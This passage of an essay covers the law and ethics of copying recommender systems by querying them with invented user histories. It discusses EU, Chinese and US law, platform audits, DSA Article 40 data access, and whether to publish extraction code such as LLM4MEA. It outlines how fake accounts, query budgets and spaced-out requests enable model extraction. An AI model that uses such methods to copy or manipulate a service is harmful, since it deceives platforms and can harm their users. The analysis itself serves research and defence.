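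### The European database right

The European Union gives makers of databases a separate right that does not require originality. The maker must show that it invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, and that someone extracted or reused all or a substantial part of them. Repeatedly taking small parts can count if together they amount to a substantial part, so the rival could not defend itself by saying that it took one list at a time. Only makers based in the EU have this right, which excludes many American platforms.

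Even if the shop spent millions on its recommender, much of that spending does not count towards the database right under *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004). The Board ran British racing and spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses, owners and races. William Hill, a bookmaker, used some of the information for online betting. The Court of Justice held that investment in "obtaining" data means the cost of finding and collecting existing information, not of creating it. The Board drew up the lists of runners itself, so that cost did not count.

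The shop's recommender creates ranked lists in much the same sense, because no list for an invented customer exists until the software calculates it. Money spent on training the model is spent on creating lists, so it would probably not give the shop a database right in them.

The shop might have a better claim to its customer records. An English appeals court decided in 2013 that a company recording goals and other events at football matches was collecting data rather than creating it, and a shop that records purchases could make a similar argument. But the rival has extracted none of those records. The lists reflect patterns in the records, but nobody could use 250,000 lists to rebuild the customers' purchase histories.

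The product catalogue is the most likely basis for a claim. The shop may have spent a lot on collecting and checking details from manufacturers, and the rival's lists could include most of the catalogue.

Even then, the shop would have to show that the copying threatened its investment. In *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021), a job site objected to a search engine that indexed its advertisements and sent people to them. The Court of Justice held that such copying infringes the right only if it endangers the maker's chance of recovering its investment in the database. A rival that kept just a number for each product, to train its surrogate, would do little harm to that investment, and much less than if it filled its own product pages with the shop's details.

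There are also exceptions for text and data mining, the analysis of large amounts of material by computer. The European Union's *Text and data mining for the purposes of scientific research* exception covers research organisations and cultural institutions that have lawful access. A broader exception covers commercial users, but an owner can opt out, so the rival would have to check whether the shop had done so.

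### Unfair competition in China

Chinese courts can protect a company's investment in a model even when the company has no copyright in it. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, had a model that turned photographs into comic-style pictures. Yiruike offered a similar effect in its camera app, B612. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found no copyright in Douyin's model but ruled for Douyin under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, according to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) quotes the judgment as holding that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests". The OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes this as the first Chinese case to protect a model's structure and parameters under that law.

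The ruling does not cover copying through queries. MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025) reports that Yiruike had unlawfully put the architecture and parameters of Douyin's model into its own app. The rival in the example trained its surrogate from scratch, so its parameters would not match the shop's. The architecture might match, but SASRec is a published design that anyone can use.

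The shop could try a broader argument under Article 2 of the same law, which requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. This leaves judges room to condemn new methods. A revision in effect since October 2025 also forbids companies to use fraud or get round technical controls to obtain data that a competitor lawfully holds, if this harms the competitor and disrupts competition. Inventing thousands of customers might count as fraud. The shop would also have to persuade a court that its lists are data it "holds", although its software makes them on request.

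The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court has accepted that a recommendation algorithm can be a trade secret. The subject of that case is closer to the example, but the case is not known to have involved copying through queries. The ruling would help the shop show that it had a secret, but the shop would still have to prove that the rival learned it from the lists.

### Taking more than the lists

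The shop's position would improve a great deal if the rival had taken something besides the lists.

| What else the rival takes | Right | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions by the shop's staff, to train the surrogate | Copyright | People wrote them, as with the headnotes in *ROSS* |
| A list of products that the staff chose and ordered | Copyright | The selection may be original |
| A former employee's knowledge of which histories reveal most | Trade secret | The method of questioning may itself be a secret, as Tishler suggests for language models |
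| Leaked purchase records | Trade secret, and perhaps the database right | The rival has the records themselves |
| The parameters, from a stolen file | Trade secret, and unfair competition in China | This resembles the Douyin case |
| A ranking method that the shop has patented | Patent | The surrogate's internal design must fall within the patent, and Jenkins notes that similar behaviour is not enough |

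The shop would need documents, witnesses or access to the surrogate to prove most of these, because a watermark in the lists would not reveal them.

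## When replication is justified

Judges in access and trade secret cases look at how a copyist gained access and what the copyist took. Whether the copying is acceptable may also depend on why the copyist wants the copy.

Suppose a program opens 5,000 accounts under invented names on a large video service, clicks through 50 videos with each and saves about 250,000 recommendation lists to train a surrogate. Four parties run this program. A rival service wants a good recommender without the cost of developing one. A seller of diet pills wants to learn which videos its fake viewers should watch to make the service recommend its clips. A university researcher wants to find out whether the service steers people who watch one fitness video towards extreme dieting. A security team hired by the service wants to know how easily an outsider could do any of this.

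| Party | Owner's consent | Deception | Harm to users | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | No | Of the service | Little directly | Keeps the copy to itself |
| Seller | No | Of the service, then of its users | Serious once the manipulation starts | Keeps everything secret |
| Researcher | No | Of the service | Small, with careful design | Publishes the findings |
| Security team | Yes | Perhaps of some staff, with the owner's agreement | Small, if it leaves real customers' records alone | Reports to the owner |

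The owner's consent allows the security team to copy the recommender, but it doesn't cover the users. If the team also tried to infer which real customers' data trained the recommender, it would be doing so without those customers' consent. The team could instead add invented customers to the training data and try to detect them.

The owner's consent can't be the only test of whether replication is justified, because then researchers could justify only the audits that owners welcomed. A service has an obvious reason to refuse a researcher who suspects it of promoting harmful videos.

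The researcher deceives the service as much as the rival does, but has a better reason. A service that knew which accounts belonged to an auditor could show them a more wholesome feed, so signing up honestly might distort the result. The rival hides only because the service would refuse access. The deception mostly affects software, since nobody reads an invented viewing history. It can affect people slightly if the service trains on the invented clicks, so the researcher should send no more queries than the question requires.

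The seller's purpose is wrong from the start, but the service can't detect it because all three outsiders produce the same traffic until the fake viewers begin promoting the clips. Openness matters partly because it gives other people evidence of purpose that they can check, as when a researcher puts the plan before an ethics board, names the funders and publishes the method. The researcher shouldn't publish the surrogate itself, because the seller could then download it and skip the 250,000 clicks.

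The researcher also probably does not need a surrogate, so the case for querying the service is stronger than the case for replicating it. Counting the dieting videos in the saved lists would answer the question for the histories in the test. A surrogate could predict the lists for millions of other histories, but many of its recommendations would differ from the service's, so a finding about the surrogate alone would be poor evidence against the service. The researcher could use the surrogate to pick out suspicious histories and then try those on the live service.

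### Investment, competition and the public interest

The main complaint against the rival is that copying lets one company free-ride on another's investment, a complaint Hulse and colleagues raise about language models.

Sokhansanj, who doesn't regard distillation as theft, also worries that a few AI companies would become more dominant if they could learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from their models. The same concern applies to recommenders, because designs such as SASRec are public and most of a video service's information about taste comes from its viewers.

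Copying may do fairly little to discourage investment in recommenders, though this is an empirical question. A surrogate goes out of date as the original changes, and a rival that only copies can't easily pull ahead. A newcomer that uses a copy to get started and then trains on its own customers' choices is closer to an ordinary competitor than one that copies the leader every month. Using 5,000 false accounts to make the copy is not justified in either case.

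AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, defends people like the researcher on other grounds. It argues that large platforms influence everything from identity to voting, and that society can hold them accountable only if it understands their algorithms. This is a strong reason to examine a video service that millions of teenagers use, but a weak one to examine a shop that sells door handles. It doesn't justify copying by the rival, who doesn't plan to share any findings with the public.

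Users also have an interest in strangers not inferring things about them. A surrogate trained on invented histories probably reveals little about any real person, so this is a stronger objection to collecting real people's feeds. Auditors therefore have to choose between test accounts, which deceive the platform but expose few people, and volunteers, who can share their feeds honestly but may also share information about their friends.

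### Audits with test accounts

Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi used test accounts to study TikTok before the 2024 US presidential election. They ran 323 experiments over 27 weeks, with accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account first watched videos that favoured one party, and the researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended, collecting more than 394,000 videos. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. The researchers analysed the recommendations directly and did not need a copy of TikTok's model.

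In audits like these, small differences in account settings, session length or the first videos watched can lead researchers to materially different conclusions, as Stravato Emes (2026) points out in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*. Recommenders also keep changing, and enforcement takes one to three years, so the system may be quite different by the time a regulator acts. A surrogate could preserve a rough picture of how the recommender behaved during the audit, but the saved lists would be better evidence.

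Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned an audit of job sites that led to *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the best-known American case on such research. They wanted to know whether the sites' ranking algorithms discriminate by race, gender or age. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs and compare where the candidates ranked. They named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as possible sites, and expected all four to have terms against false information or fake accounts.

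Under the plan, every false profile and job advertisement would state that it was not real, so that no genuine applicant or employer wasted time on it. The researchers would pay where a site charged for access and keep the load on its servers low. Wilson had already obtained funding and an ethics board's approval. With such labels, an auditor can give a ranking system false data without deceiving people, though a system that reads the text of a profile might rank a labelled one differently.

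Wilson and Mislove sued the US government before running the audit, because they feared prosecution under the CFAA. Mislove testified about the risk of exposing students to criminal charges. A senior Justice Department official did not expect such a prosecution, but would not call it impossible.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in March 2020 that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. The judge reasoned that terms are long, changeable and often hard to find, so they give poor warning of criminal liability. Enforcing them through criminal law would also turn each website into "its own criminal jurisdiction". The researchers could still face civil claims. Because the judge read the Act this way, the ruling did not decide whether the First Amendment protects such audits. The American Civil Liberties Union's Washington branch, which represented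 the researchers, calls the ruling "just one judge's opinion" in ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*. But the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly a year later in *Van Buren*, which gives the ruling more support than that description suggests.

### The dispute over Instagram

Over 14 months from March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed an AlgorithmWatch browser add-on that copied the posts in their Instagram feeds to a database. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians were likely to reach more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook (now Meta), which owned Instagram, denied both findings. AlgorithmWatch accepts that it could not audit the algorithm precisely.

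In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms, which ban automated data collection, and that it would move to "more formal engagement" if the two organisations did not resolve the issue. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. It ended the project on 13 July and deleted the data it held, because an organisation of its size could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them", and said it had looked for ways to continue the project without violating users' privacy.

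Facebook also argued that the add-on broke European data protection law by collecting pictures from people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its published code deleted such data as soon as it reached the server. This helps, but doesn't fully answer the objection, because sending someone's picture to a server is already a use of their data. Removing the pictures inside the volunteer's browser would have been safer.

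A platform can also use privacy as a convenient argument. CJR's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* (2021) reports that Facebook warned New York University's Ad Observatory in October 2020 about a browser extension that collected information from Facebook, then blocked the researchers in August 2021. Facebook cited an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to AlgorithmWatch, the FTC called Facebook's claim "inaccurate" and said the agency supported the project.

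Neither project required researchers to invent users. If a platform can stop honest volunteers by citing its terms, researchers must either work in secret or give up, which strengthens the case for a legal right of access.

### What Article 40 allows

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers such a right. It places special duties on online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. These include TikTok, X, Zalando, Temu and, since August 2026, Reddit and ChatGPT (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The companies must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or children, and can face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These rules do not apply to smaller services.

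Article 40 of the Digital Services Act creates two routes to data. Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a platform for data that is already public on its site. They must study systemic risks in the EU and be independent of commercial interests, but they don't need a university post or a European address. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to provide this access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X's acceptance rate was 4.7% in May 2024 and that the Commission also objected to X's ban on scraping by researchers. The German site netzpolitik.org reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission believes eligible researchers can scrape public data without a platform's approval, and that a platform can't forbid this outright in its terms.

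National courts can enforce the right too. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data before the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the case and concludes that researchers can sue where they are based.

Article 40(4) covers data that is not public. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can require the platform to provide the data. A *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the details. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, declare their independence from commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. They can ask for records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations and the results of tests on new features. A platform's commercial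 concerns may justify stricter security, but are not automatically grounds for refusal.

In practice, this route is barely available so far. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, to study paid political content on TikTok. The Irish regulator, which handles most large platforms, rejected the application in February 2026. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the application failed five of seven requirements. The two researchers could not prove that they qualified as researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the regulator. They still defend strict checks for such sensitive data, but advise colleagues to treat the application as a legal case, prepared with their university's lawyers and security staff, rather than as a grant proposal.

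Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. On 4 December the Commission asked for public comments on how the whole Digital Services Act is working, and it aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

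### Data or a replica?

Even a successful applicant has no right to receive the recommender itself. Peers distinguishes the platforms' duty to explain their algorithms to regulators from their duty to give researchers data. It is less clear whether researchers may use that data to build a replica. CDT Europe (2023), a digital rights group, told the Commission that Article 40 could support projects that reverse engineer recommenders. The delegated regulation also supports this reading, because it bars platforms from restricting researchers' analytical tools, and training a model is a way of analysing data.

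The application, however, has to show that the data is necessary for studying a particular risk, so wanting a copy of the recommender would not be enough. A regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment without taking the data away. A surrogate trained on real viewing histories might reveal whose records it learned from, so the regulator would have good reason to keep the model there too. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, the Irish regulator can also end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions. Selling the surrogate would conflict with the independence requirement.

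Platforms may also resist by interpreting "data" narrowly. Neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that platforms tend to limit it to anonymised, predefined datasets. Such datasets might show how often dieting videos appeared, but not which user histories led to them.

Neither route clearly covers the lists in the four-party example. A Commission representative quoted in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* treats posts, likes and shares as public, but records of what individual users saw as data that requires vetting. Lists made for invented viewers contain nobody's private history, but the public cannot see them. The Article 40(12) right to scrape may therefore not cover them. Article 40(4) gives access to existing records, but no clear right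 to send a recommender invented histories and see what it returns.

Researchers still need some way to check the data platforms give them. Stravato Emes cites studies in which the platforms' official research tools left out about half of the content users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. The Commission's representative recommends comparing platform data with other sources. Test accounts could be one such source, and a modest number would be easier to justify than the 5,000 needed for a replica.

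### Good-faith research in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 40. In May 2022, however, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It defined this as work done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way that avoids harm and mainly serves to make products or services safer. The department also said that some breaches of terms of service do not by themselves justify charges. One of its examples was creating fictional accounts on hiring sites, much as Wilson and Mislove had planned to do.

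The policy would help someone who copied a recommender to show its owner that outsiders could copy it. The researcher studying dieting videos is not looking for a security flaw, so they would rely more on *Sandvig*, *Van Buren* and the department's examples. The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so it does not stop a state prosecution or a lawsuit by the platform. It also gives no one the right to build or keep a copy. Someone who copied a recommender to demonstrate a weakness and then sold the copy would have difficulty claiming that the work was good-faith research.

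### Publishing the attack

Researchers who develop an extraction method also have to decide whether to publish the code, which a rival or a seller could use as easily as a security team. Zhao and colleagues released the code for LLM4MEA, the attack in which a language model plays the customer. In their ethics statement, they write that they want to raise awareness of the risks and that their goal is "not to facilitate misuse". They point to a simple defence but accept that no definitive solution to such attacks exists.

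But good intentions don't limit what other people do with the code. The statement gives no estimate of how much easier the release makes an attack, or who might use the code. Zhao and colleagues also describe the $38 cost of the slower version as "a reasonable investment for data collection and training high-performance recommenders", which is advice for a rival.

The release is still defensible, mainly because it adds little to what an attacker could already do. Yue and colleagues had published extraction code in 2021, and LLM4MEA's average gain over the better of two simple methods is small. The release also leaves out the steps that would be hardest on a live service, such as opening thousands of accounts without attracting attention. Zhao and colleagues tested LLM4MEA only on public datasets, so they put no platform's customers at risk. Publishing methods also helps defenders. Because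 other teams could rerun the 2021 attack, owners know to look for random histories as well as realistic ones.

Security researchers often warn a company privately and give it time to fix a flaw before they publish. This works poorly here, because any service that shows its recommendations has the weakness, and there is no single owner to warn or complete fix to wait for. The decision to release code should instead depend on whether it helps attackers more than defenders. A tool that opened false accounts, passed identity checks and spaced out its requests to avoid detection would help attackers a great deal, and a private report could tell platforms most of what they needed to know. Researchers should generally keep such a tool private, along with any surrogate trained on a live service.
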